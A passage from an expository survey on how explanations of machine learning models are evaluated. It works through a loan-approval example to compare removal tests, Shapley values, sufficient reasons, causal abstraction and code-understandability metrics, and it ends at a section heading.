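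Removing inputs only one at a time can be misleading. If an applicant has both savings and a guarantor, and either is enough for the bank to approve the loan, removing one doesn't change the decision. Each seems to have no effect, yet the bank would reject an applicant who had neither. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective leaves the other two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases with several sufficient causes, and points out that they also occur inside networks, where one part can make up for another that researchers have switched off.

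Removal tests and human judgments can rank explanations differently. The ERASER texts come with words or sentences that people marked as evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with these markings as a measure of plausibility only. They ranked the words in film reviews by attention, the weight a network gives to each word when it combines them, and by LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the text. Attention rankings matched the human markings better (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME rankings had higher comprehensiveness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking).

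A text with many words missing does not look like anything the model saw in training, so its confidence may drop because the text is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. Some researchers retrain the model on incomplete texts to avoid this, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, they are then testing a different model from the one they wanted to explain. (A later section covers how developers can inflate removal scores.)

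The loan rule works on any combination of answers, but "no savings" is still an answer, not a missing one. One could instead treat a removed answer as unknown and average over "yes" and "no". Then "job and savings" still has a sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness falls to 0.5, because half of the possible applicants with a guarantor have a job. The longest explanation, which cites all three answers, now gets the highest score, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.625.

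### Sharing out the credit

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members and the output is the winnings. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list the main axioms:

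- dummy: an input that makes no difference gets 0
- efficiency: the values add up to the total change in output
- linearity: if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs
- symmetry: inputs that play the same role get the same value.

To calculate the values, one needs a function *v* that gives the output when only some of the inputs are present. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, once *v* is fixed there is only one way to satisfy all the axioms:

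*value of input i = sum over sets S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

Here n is the number of inputs and s is the number in the set S. If the inputs are added one at a time, the value of input i is the change in the output when i is added, averaged over all possible orders.

For the loan rule, suppose an applicant starts by answering "no" to everything. The answers can be changed to "yes" in six orders. In the two orders that begin with the job, the second change brings approval. That change is the savings in one order and the guarantor in the other. In the other four orders, the job brings approval. The values are therefore 4/6, or 2/3, for the job and 1/6 each for the savings and the guarantor.

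Now suppose that missing answers are unknown, independent of each other, and "yes" half the time. The bank approves three of the eight combinations, so the output starts at 3/8. The job adds 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four, for an average of 11/24. The savings add 1/8 in the two orders where they come first, 1/4 in the order where they come second, after the job, and nothing in the other three. Their average is 1/12, as is the guarantor's.

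Both sets of values satisfy the axioms. The baseline, meaning whatever stands in for the missing inputs, is a choice that the axioms do not make, and other baselines give still other values:

| Comparison | Job | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with none of the three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Someone with only a job | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Someone with savings and a guarantor but no job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
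| The average over all eight combinations | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The job gets all the credit in one row and none in another. This is reasonable if the values are meant to explain why the bank treated this applicant differently from a particular other person, but it is a problem if someone reports them as "the importance of each factor" without naming the comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the results fundamentally.

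SHAP, the most popular tool for these calculations, estimates *v* from the model's average output over inputs that match the known ones. When inputs are related, this average can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the bank's form also asks for a payslip, which everyone with a job has and nobody else does, but the rule ignores the answer. If job, savings and guarantor are still "yes" half the time, the exact values are 7/32 each for the job and the unused payslip, and 3/32 each for the savings and the guarantor. The dummy axiom still holds for *v*, because learning about the payslip changes the expected output, but it no longer holds for the rule itself.

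Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of how diabetes progresses. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the other seven also got nonzero values. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs got identical values, because no two patients matched exactly on any measurement. They recommend a fixed baseline, which restores the guarantee that unused inputs get 0. However, someone has to choose that baseline.

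A single number for each input also cannot describe how inputs work together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values fit intuition for additive models but can be uninformative for other models. For example, a bank might give applicants 2/3 of a point for a job, 1/6 for savings and 1/6 for a guarantor, and set the size of the loan in proportion to the points. For an applicant with all three, and an all-"no" baseline, the Shapley values are the same as those of the loan rule. But if that applicant loses their savings, this bank offers a smaller loan, whereas under the loan rule the loss changes the decision only if they also lose the guarantor.

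### Reasons that guarantee the output

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Barceló and colleagues used sufficient reasons to compare models. A sufficient reason is minimal if leaving out any value makes it insufficient. The approved applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons, "job and savings" and "job and guarantor", so each loan officer gave one of them.

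Under the loan rule, a set of answers is a sufficient reason exactly when it passes the sufficiency test with removed answers set to "no". A "yes" never hurts an applicant, so "no" is the worst case. Under other rules, the two tests can differ. Suppose the bank also rejects anyone with an unpaid debt, and this applicant has none. With removed answers set to "no", "job and savings" still scores 0 for sufficiency. But it is no longer a sufficient reason, because someone with a job, savings and a debt would be turned down. The sufficient reason has to include the absence of debt.

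A simple procedure finds one minimal reason by starting with all the values and dropping each in turn unless the output could then change. For the loan applicant, dropping the savings first leads to "job and guarantor", and dropping the guarantor first leads to "job and savings". Both reasons are exact, but the order of the checks determines which one the applicant hears.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the term contrastive explanation for a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the decision if their values changed. This applicant has two such sets, one containing only the job and the other containing the savings and guarantor. Every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, so a complete list of one kind is enough to work out the other.

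The procedure's running time depends on the model, because each step has to check whether a set of values is a sufficient reason. This check is quick for decision trees and linear models but not for multilayer networks. Listing every minimal reason can be hard even when finding one is easy, because the number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues propose checking only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This is fast, but the guarantee covers only the sample. If everyone with a job in a bank's records also had savings or a guarantor, "job" alone would pass as a sufficient reason for approval. A full guarantee, however, covers combinations that may never occur in practice, which can make an explanation longer than it needs to be.

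### Do Shapley values show which inputs matter?

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued in a series of papers that Shapley values can mislead people about which inputs matter. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), they define an input as relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Contrary to their expectations, they found small examples where an irrelevant input has a nonzero Shapley value and others where a relevant input has a value of 0.

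One of them can be written as a loan rule. Another bank decides by savings if the applicant has a job, and by whether there is a guarantor if not. It rejects an applicant who has a job and a guarantor but no savings. The only minimal sufficient reason is "job and no savings", so the guarantor is irrelevant. But if each answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the guarantor has a Shapley value of 1/8, because it comes before the job in half of the orders and in those raises the chance of approval by 1/4.

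If an applicant to this bank has a job, savings and a guarantor, the job is relevant because "job and savings" is a minimal sufficient reason. But the job's Shapley value is 0, because its effects on the chance of approval cancel out. Learning that the applicant has a job raises that chance by 1/4 if only the savings are known, lowers it by 1/4 if only the guarantor is known, and makes no difference otherwise.

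Létoffé and colleagues give a starker example with a numerical output. If input A is "yes", the output is always 1. If A is "no", the output is 1.5 when input B is "yes" and −0.5 when B is "no". When both are "yes", A alone fixes the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while B's is 0.25. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones for yes/no functions with any number of inputs, so such cases are not limited to tiny models.

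How damaging this is depends on how people interpret the values. The guarantor's 1/8 is correct as the average change in expected output as the answers come in, but wrong as a measure of whether the guarantor mattered once the bank knew about the job. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an earlier claim that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and their counterexamples refute it if "influence" means relevance in their sense.

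*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to the function that SHAP uses for *v*, not to Shapley values themselves. Létoffé and colleagues replace that function with one that is 1 if a set of inputs is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. In the example with A and B, this gives A all the credit. For the original loan rule, it gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same values as with the all-"no" baseline.

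The repair makes the calculation harder. Huang and Marques-Silva note that for some kinds of model, computers can find ordinary Shapley values quickly, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a value that is 0 exactly when an input is irrelevant would also reveal whether the input is relevant, so there is probably no fast way to compute such a value for those models.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how the corrected values and SHAP's values ranked the inputs on 11 data sets, scoring similarity from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Average scores ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation fits several of the data sets but is too strong for the iris data. The differences also count as errors by SHAP only if one accepts sufficient reasons as the standard. Huang and Marques-Silva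 had earlier tested SHAP without that assumption, by comparing it with the exact Shapley values it is meant to approximate. On six small data sets, SHAP ranked the inputs in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

### Matching an algorithm to the inside of a model

Sufficient reasons and exact Shapley values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. Two programs that always make the same decisions get the same scores, even if they work differently. For example, a programmer could write the loan rule in two ways:

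- The points program gives 1 point each for savings and a guarantor and stores the total. It then adds 2 points for a job and approves the loan at 3 points.
- The two-check program works out whether the applicant has a job and savings, and whether they have a job and a guarantor. It stores both results and approves the loan if either is "yes".

One explanation of the programs is that they first work out whether the applicant has a backup (savings or a guarantor) and then combine this with the job. This is right about the points program but wrong about the two-check program, which never works out the backup separately.

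*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) gives a general theory for testing explanations of how a model works. A researcher writes the explanation as a simple algorithm and matches each of its steps to a part of the model. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which means running the model on a base input while replacing the value of one part with the value it takes on a source input. If the explanation is right, making the same swap in the simple algorithm should give the same output.

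In one test, the base is an applicant with only a job, and the source is an applicant with savings and a guarantor but no job. The bank rejects both. Copying the backup from the source into the base should lead to approval, since the base applicant has a job. In the points program, copying the stored total gives 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the program approves the loan as predicted. In the two-check program, both stored results are "no" for the source, so copying them leads to a rejection.

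The usual score is the share of swaps that come out right:

*interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps with the same output in the model and the algorithm / all swaps*

With eight possible applicants, there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source. The points program matches the explanation on all 64, for an accuracy of 100%. After a swap, the two-check program always gives the source applicant's decision. This differs from the explanation's prediction when only one of the two applicants has a job and the source has a backup, which happens in 24 pairs. The explanation's accuracy for the two-check program is therefore 40/64, or 62.5%, even though it is wrong about how that program works. A score like this is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong explanation would score.

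A low score can also have a harmless cause. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that correctly computes whether two inputs are both "yes". It adds two internal numbers and answers "yes" if the total is above 1. Each number mostly reflects one input, but the other input also adds 0.05 to it. When both inputs are "yes", the numbers are 0.5 and 0.55, which total 1.05. If one of these numbers is swapped for its value from a run where the other input was "no", the total falls to 1 or less and the network wrongly answers "no". Six of the 32 swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. A single round of training on a swap raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

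In large networks, concepts are usually spread over many activations, so there may be no single part to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the measure to such cases by first rotating the activations into new coordinates, in which one group of numbers may correspond to one step of the algorithm. Training finds the rotation. This allows researchers to test explanations that they could never have matched to individual activations, but it also gives them many more ways to find a match. (The section on whether the measures can pick out one correct explanation returns to this, with impossibility results and explanations that fit random networks.)

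The number of swaps grows quickly too. One example in *Causal Abstraction* has two pairs of objects, each object with one of three shapes. The task is to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. There are only 81 inputs, but 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources. For larger models, researchers have to test a sample of the combinations, which can miss rare failures.

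### What a computer can check

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues argue that neural networks are easier to study than brains or economies in one respect, because researchers can measure and change every number inside them exactly. They conclude that experiments can falsify claims about a network's structure. On this view, testing an explanation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, since anyone who makes the same changes to the same network gets the same result. This is an advantage over asking people whether an explanation seems right.

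Zhou and Shah call the evaluation of faithfulness fundamentally ill-posed, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare an explanation with. For a large network, a computer can determine whether a particular change has the predicted effect, but a person still has to decide which changes to test and how much error to accept. Geiger and colleagues agree that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation. Average faithfulness may be enough for some uses, but a safety-critical use may require the explanation to hold for every input in some range.

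These definitions also do little to keep explanations short. A complete copy of a network is a perfectly accurate explanation of it and would match it on every swap. Minimal sufficient reasons leave out unnecessary inputs, but a minimal reason for an image could still contain hundreds of pixels.

The wording of an explanation doesn't affect its scores either. If the bank's database stores the job in field 4 and the savings in field 17, an applicant could not understand the explanation "field 4 and field 17", but it is exactly as accurate as "job and savings".

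Accuracy also doesn't determine which true explanation suits a person's purpose. Suppose a bank rejects someone who has no job, no savings and no guarantor. "No job" is a minimal sufficient reason, because nobody without a job gets a loan. But if the applicant finds a job, the bank will still reject them. An explanation meant to help them get a loan would have to mention that they also need savings or a guarantor.

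## The case against a single measure

An explanation of a loan decision can be true and still be the wrong one for the person who asked. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that no formula could measure interpretability or explanation quality in general. Barbiero and colleagues cite a 2023 claim that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability does not exist and never will. They responded by proposing one, but the sceptics' arguments apply to any single definition.

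### Aims that conflict

A single measure may not serve all of Lipton's aims, because an explanation that is better for one aim can be worse for another. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe two uses that need different explanations. When a service robot does something surprising, its user wants to feel comfortable with it and make better use of it. Sheh and Monteath think an explanation the user will readily accept may work better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. Someone investigating a self-driving car needs the true reason, and will put up with a difficult explanation to get it. A score that rewards plausibility would suit the robot's user but could favour explanations that mislead the investigator.

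*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes the field's goals as "diverse and often contradicting" and lists privacy among them. European data protection law calls for both privacy and interpretability, and *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (2019) treats the two as a trade-off for designers. For example, a bank could explain a decision by showing the applicant similar past customers, but those customers might object to having their information shared.

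A weighted average can turn conflicting aims into one number. Suppose a short explanation scores 0.9 for ease and 0.6 for faithfulness, while a detailed one scores 0.5 and 1. If faithfulness has weight *w* and ease has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

*short: 0.9 − 0.3w*

*detailed: 0.5 + 0.5w*

The short explanation ranks higher if the weight *w* is below ½, and the detailed one ranks higher if it is above. The robot's user and the investigator would choose different weights.

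This argument is compatible with having a separate measure for each aim. Lalor and Guo, for instance, only try to measure how hard an algorithm is to understand. The conflict between aims is a reason not to use their score for other purposes, but it doesn't show that the score is a bad measure of that difficulty.

### Different questions about one decision

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The computer scientist Tim Miller, who urged AI researchers to learn from psychology and philosophy, made these contrastive questions central to his account of explanation.

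Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who has no savings and no guarantor. It approved the applicant's sister, who has savings but no guarantor, and their neighbour, who has a guarantor but no savings. All three have jobs. "You have no savings" fully answers "Why did you reject me rather than my sister?" It does not answer "Why did you reject me rather than my neighbour?", because the neighbour has no savings either. A formula that does not take the question as an input would have to give this explanation the same score in both cases.

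Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that AI researchers often use "contrastive" for a different question, namely what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan. The answer to that question is hypothetical, since either savings or a guarantor would be enough, whereas answering a contrastive question requires a fact about the actual case.

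Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, which Páez thinks is impossible for most black-box models. He wants researchers to aim for understanding instead, because people can gain it from something that is partly false. A subway map changes the distances between stations, but passengers can rely on it because the lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for representations like this. Whether a map is true enough depends on its use, so an engineer planning a new tunnel would need a different one.

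Páez judges a simplified model of a black box by how well it matches the original, how clearly users are told about its limitations, and whether the intended users can understand it. Their understanding depends on their background, expertise and how much time they have. He found that researchers had entirely neglected how much time users have.

One reply is to make the question part of the formula. Shapley values already allow this, because someone has to choose a baseline. The lack of savings accounts for the whole difference when the sister is the baseline, and the lack of a guarantor does when the neighbour is. So Páez's argument counts only against formulas that leave out the question and the user. Including the question does make a formula harder to apply, since people often don't say which comparison they have in mind.

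### Getting the benefits another way

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether the field needs the concept. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a proposed formula captures it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable. Their definition is clearer about what people interpret, but "understandable" is as hard to define as "interpretable".

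Krishnan also argues that interpretability is often a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. In her view, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. An auditor could test whether a bank discriminates against women by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without knowing how the bank's model works.

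Knowing how a model works may not justify its decisions either. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a similar case with two examples. The first is paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines, though scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. The second is a simple rule for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule, but nobody would trust it. Babic and colleagues would ask for evidence that a system is reliable and good moral reasons for how it distributes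 benefits and harms.

The organ example also shows when interpretability is useful. Anyone who reads the rule will notice the red sports car, but an auditor who only tests the outputs has to think of comparing drivers of red sports cars with other patients. Other methods can replace interpretability when people know what they are looking for, but they are less useful for problems nobody has thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim traced the demand for interpretability to this difficulty in specifying everything that matters.

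Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate but more interpretable systems may reduce the benefits of medical AI and even harm patients.

### Scoring several qualities separately

Other researchers do want to evaluate explanations, but on several qualities at once. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, propose three:

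- predictive accuracy: how well the model fits the data
- descriptive accuracy: how well the explanation matches what the model has learned
- relevancy: whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into their problem.

The explanation "the bank approves people who have jobs" has a descriptive accuracy of 7/8, because it is wrong only about applicants who have a job and nothing else. Rewording it cannot improve predictive accuracy, which depends on how well the bank's rule predicts who will repay. Its relevancy depends on the reader. It is enough for someone without a job who is wondering whether to apply, but it doesn't help someone with a job who is wondering whether to look for a guarantor.

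The bank could raise the descriptive accuracy to 100% by simplifying its rule to match the explanation, but it might then lend to more people who don't repay. *A New Causal Rule Learning Approach to Interpretable Estimation* (2023) describes the general choice as one between a black box with higher predictive accuracy and a simpler model with higher descriptive accuracy. According to Singh et al. (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, relevancy often plays a key role in this choice. But relevancy has no formula, so the choice still depends on judgement. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* gives three formal versions of descriptive accuracy, so that isn't a single quantity either.

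Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a longer list of properties for judging explanations of neural networks, taken from the philosophy of science. They call a property an explanatory virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. They require every explanation to be testable and to trace causes step by step. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important of the other virtues. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts data that its author had not seen.

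An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, but a different goddess would do just as well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, has no such spare parts, and it correctly predicts that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula is

*hv = log(accuracy) − complexity*

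Accuracy here means the probability of the observed data if the explanation is right. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit gives a higher value. The definition should also require that no small edit gives an equal value, or replacing Demeter would not count against the myth, since the change affects neither accuracy nor complexity.

Measured in bits, this formula is the total description length from the section on brevity, with the sign reversed. It combines two virtues into a single number, and which explanation scores better can depend on the amount of data. If the bank's form has 20 questions and all eight combinations of job, savings and guarantor are equally common, the short explanation, "The bank goes by the job, with one exception in eight", takes about 6.3 bits, ignoring the bits needed to state the error rate, and leaves about 0.54 bits per decision unexplained. The full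 rule takes about 18 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The short explanation has the lower total after 8 decisions, about 11 bits against 18, but after 80 decisions its total is about 50 bits, while the full rule's is still about 18.

Scoring virtues separately can favour the worse explanation. One of the virtues, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects different observations:

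*co-explanation = log(probability of all the observations together / product of their separate probabilities)*

Suppose a bank approves two qualified applicants, and someone suggests that the manager approves everybody when in a good mood and rejects everybody when in a bad one, with each mood equally likely. Each approval then has a probability of ½, and so does the pair, so the co-explanation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Under the bank's real rule, both approvals are certain, and the co-explanation is log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0. The real rule scores lower on co-explanation despite its higher accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that conspiracy theories also tend to connect many facts, and that their main weakness is a lack of simplicity.

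The other extreme is a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is accurate, testable and causal, and it even amounts to a proof of the network's output for that input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider it a poor explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing new. The example also suggests that Páez goes too far in saying that black boxes rule out true explanations. True explanations are available, but it is hard to find one short enough to be useful.

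When virtues conflict, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that can't be improved on one virtue without giving up some of another. Researchers can then choose among these according to their purpose. This rules out explanations that are worse in every respect but keeps both the short explanation of the bank's decisions, which is simpler, and the full rule, which is more accurate. The pluralists also disagree about what to score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues are signs of truth, so none of them measures what Murdoch and colleagues call relevancy.

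### One precise question at a time

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should have decided what its methods were for before developing them. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three major machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined the goal and only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate. The team answered 25 of the classification questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22.

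Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents named 6 classes of explanation and 40 methods, 16 of them for feature attribution. The authors acknowledge that this variety might only reflect different tasks. But 15 of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which is a clearer sign of trouble. Eight had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Even so, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

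Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly recommend defining one concrete problem, including what is being explained and to whom. The definition doesn't have to be purely mathematical. They give the example of methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, a goal clear enough for others to test the results against. They would also treat proxy metrics such as sparsity as hypotheses. Researchers would have to show that a metric predicts how well people do a particular task before relying on it.

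This approach is consistent with the sceptics' point that no measure suits every purpose, but it still requires precision. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that claims about a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, requirements that could apply to any question.

Critics might object that useful methods came before theory in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models' predictions improve, while researchers working on explanations have no such clear signal. This is less true of teams with a concrete goal, such as finding bugs, which they can count. Researchers may also end up with 40 precise definitions that are as hard to choose between as the 40 methods.

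### The example of privacy

Privacy was once a vague idea too. Data holders tried removing names, and later hiding each person's record among similar ones. Attackers could often get around these measures by combining the data with other sources. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, took a different approach. It compares two datasets that differ only in one person's record. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible result

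*probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other*

A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a bank asks its customers whether they have ever missed a payment, and each customer's phone reports the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite with probability ¼. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has missed a payment as from someone who hasn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

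The definition clearly specifies the adversary, who may know everyone else's records and have any amount of outside data. Even then, the limit on what the result can reveal about this person holds. The guarantee also composes, which means one can calculate the combined effect of several releases. If the bank repeats the survey with fresh randomness, a pair of answers can be at most nine times as likely from one kind of customer as from the other, and the two values of ε add up to about 2.2.

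*Towards a Privacy Research Roadmap for the Computing Community* (2016) cites differential privacy as a success of precise definition. A precise definition lets people debate whether it suits a purpose separately from whether a technology satisfies it. But most privacy goals still had no such definition, and differential privacy doesn't settle how much privacy is enough. *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability* (2021) tested values of the privacy parameter ε from 0.5 to 10. For two datasets that differ in one record, an ε of 0.5 means a result can be at most about 1.6 times as likely with one as with the other. At 10, the limit is about 22,000 times.

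Sufficient reasons may be the closest counterpart to differential privacy in interpretability. They hold even if an adversary chooses all the other inputs, and they compose. If "job and savings" determines a bank's decision and "no accidents" determines an insurer's, all three facts together determine both decisions. The combined reason is at most as long as the two separate reasons together, much as the values of ε add up. Compact proofs also give a worst-case guarantee, but they compose badly because errors compound.

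Neither guarantee covers whether anyone understands the explanation, and in this respect interpretability differs from privacy. Privacy researchers can ignore differences between attackers, because a guarantee that holds against the most capable attacker holds against all of them. The worst case for interpretability is the least capable reader, and no explanation of a large network will be clear to every reader. A definition that guarantees understanding therefore has to specify the reader.

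## Whether simpler structure means better human understanding

Most of the formulas described so far assume that a simpler structure is easier to understand. Software engineers began testing this assumption on people before machine learning researchers did. Professional developers spend more than half their time working out what code does, so companies would like a tool that warns them when code is getting too hard to follow.

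### Metrics computed from code

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. Most describe the code, such as its length or cyclomatic complexity. Eleven describe the documentation, and five concern the developer's experience and how widely used the code's outside components are. The team chose 50 Java methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) from ten existing systems and recruited 63 people, mostly students, with 13 professional developers. Each person studied up to eight methods and said whether they understood each one. If they said yes, the method disappeared and they answered three questions about it, such as what an abbreviation stood for or why the method called another piece of code. This produced 444 evaluations.

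Scalabrino and colleagues found that none of the metrics correlated strongly with any measure of understanding. They used Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures order every pair of cases. It is 1 if the orders always match, 0 if they match half the time and −1 if they are always opposite. The strongest correlation was about 0.16 in size. Ignoring ties, a metric with that correlation puts two cases in the right order 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the team dropped metrics that largely duplicated others, 73 remained, and 51 of these did not reach 0.1 on any measure of understanding.

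Combining the metrics helped a little. The best statistical model was wrong about a third of the time when predicting whether a person would get at least two of the three questions right, compared with about half the time for guessing.

The results were poor partly because readers differ. Scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Scalabrino and colleagues describe four lines of code that look up a website's cookies and pass them on. The names are clear and there are no branches, but a developer who has never used the cookie library may not know what happens when there are no cookies. This supports Lalor and Guo's decision to include the reader in their score. But years of Java experience correlated at only 0.13 with correct answers, so a rough measure of what people know is not enough.

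The results look better for Cognitive Complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Each condition or loop adds 1 point, plus 1 for every condition or loop that it sits inside. Each run of ANDs or run of ORs adds 1 more. The loan rule scores 3 if a programmer writes it as a single condition, with one point each for the condition, the AND and the OR. It scores 4 if the programmer checks for a job first and nests the check for savings or a guarantor inside that, because the nested check adds 2 points. McCabe's measure is 4 for both versions.

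SonarSource looked at 22 open-source projects and counted a team as accepting the metric if it fixed code with high scores. 77% of teams did, but developers may fix code because a tool flags it, even if they find it easy to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, looked for better evidence in earlier experiments. They found ten with usable data, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations, and calculated how well SonarSource's metric matched the results.

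| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

If the metric works, people should take longer to understand code with a higher score, answer fewer questions about it correctly and find it harder. The average correlations all have the expected sign, but the one for correct answers is close to zero. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think people probably made up for harder code by spending longer on it, so the difficulty affected their times more than their answers.

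The 0.54 is closer to Scalabrino and colleagues' 0.16 than it looks. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged all the participants' results for each piece of code before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the differences between readers. They also converted their correlations to Pearson's scale, on which 0.16 would become about 0.25. The metric may therefore predict readers' average time fairly well but an individual reader's time poorly. Longer code also tends to have more conditions and to take longer to read, so some of the correlation with time could be due to length.

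*An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) compared the metrics directly. Three master's students repaired faults in 32 Java methods. They eventually succeeded every time, so the study measured difficulty by repair time, which averaged 28 minutes. Predictions from SonarSource's metric were off by 31% on average, the same as predictions from the number of lines, while McCabe's older measure did slightly better at 27%. Combining metrics did not help. Always guessing the average time would probably have been off by about a third, so none of the metrics added much. Three participants are too few to support conclusions about programmers in general, but the results give no evidence that SonarSource's metric is an improvement.

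A much larger study, *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (Esposito, Janes and colleagues, 2023), asked 216 developers with one to four years of Java experience to rate how understandable 12 classes (groups of related methods) were. The ratings correlated at −0.38 with McCabe's measure and −0.33 with SonarSource's. Developers mostly agreed that low-scoring classes were easy, but they disagreed about high-scoring ones. One class scored 110 on McCabe's measure and 0 on SonarSource's, probably because many of its methods were empty. Of the 195 people who rated it, 53 found it hard and 81 found it easy. The study collected only opinions and did not test whether the developers had understood the classes.

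A real correlation may be of no practical use. An earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.23 between how hard code is to understand and how many false alarms it sets off in verifiers, programs that try to prove code correct. In *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) added the number of warnings to six statistical models that already used other facts about the code and the developer, but the models' predictions did not significantly improve.

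### Which measure of understanding to believe

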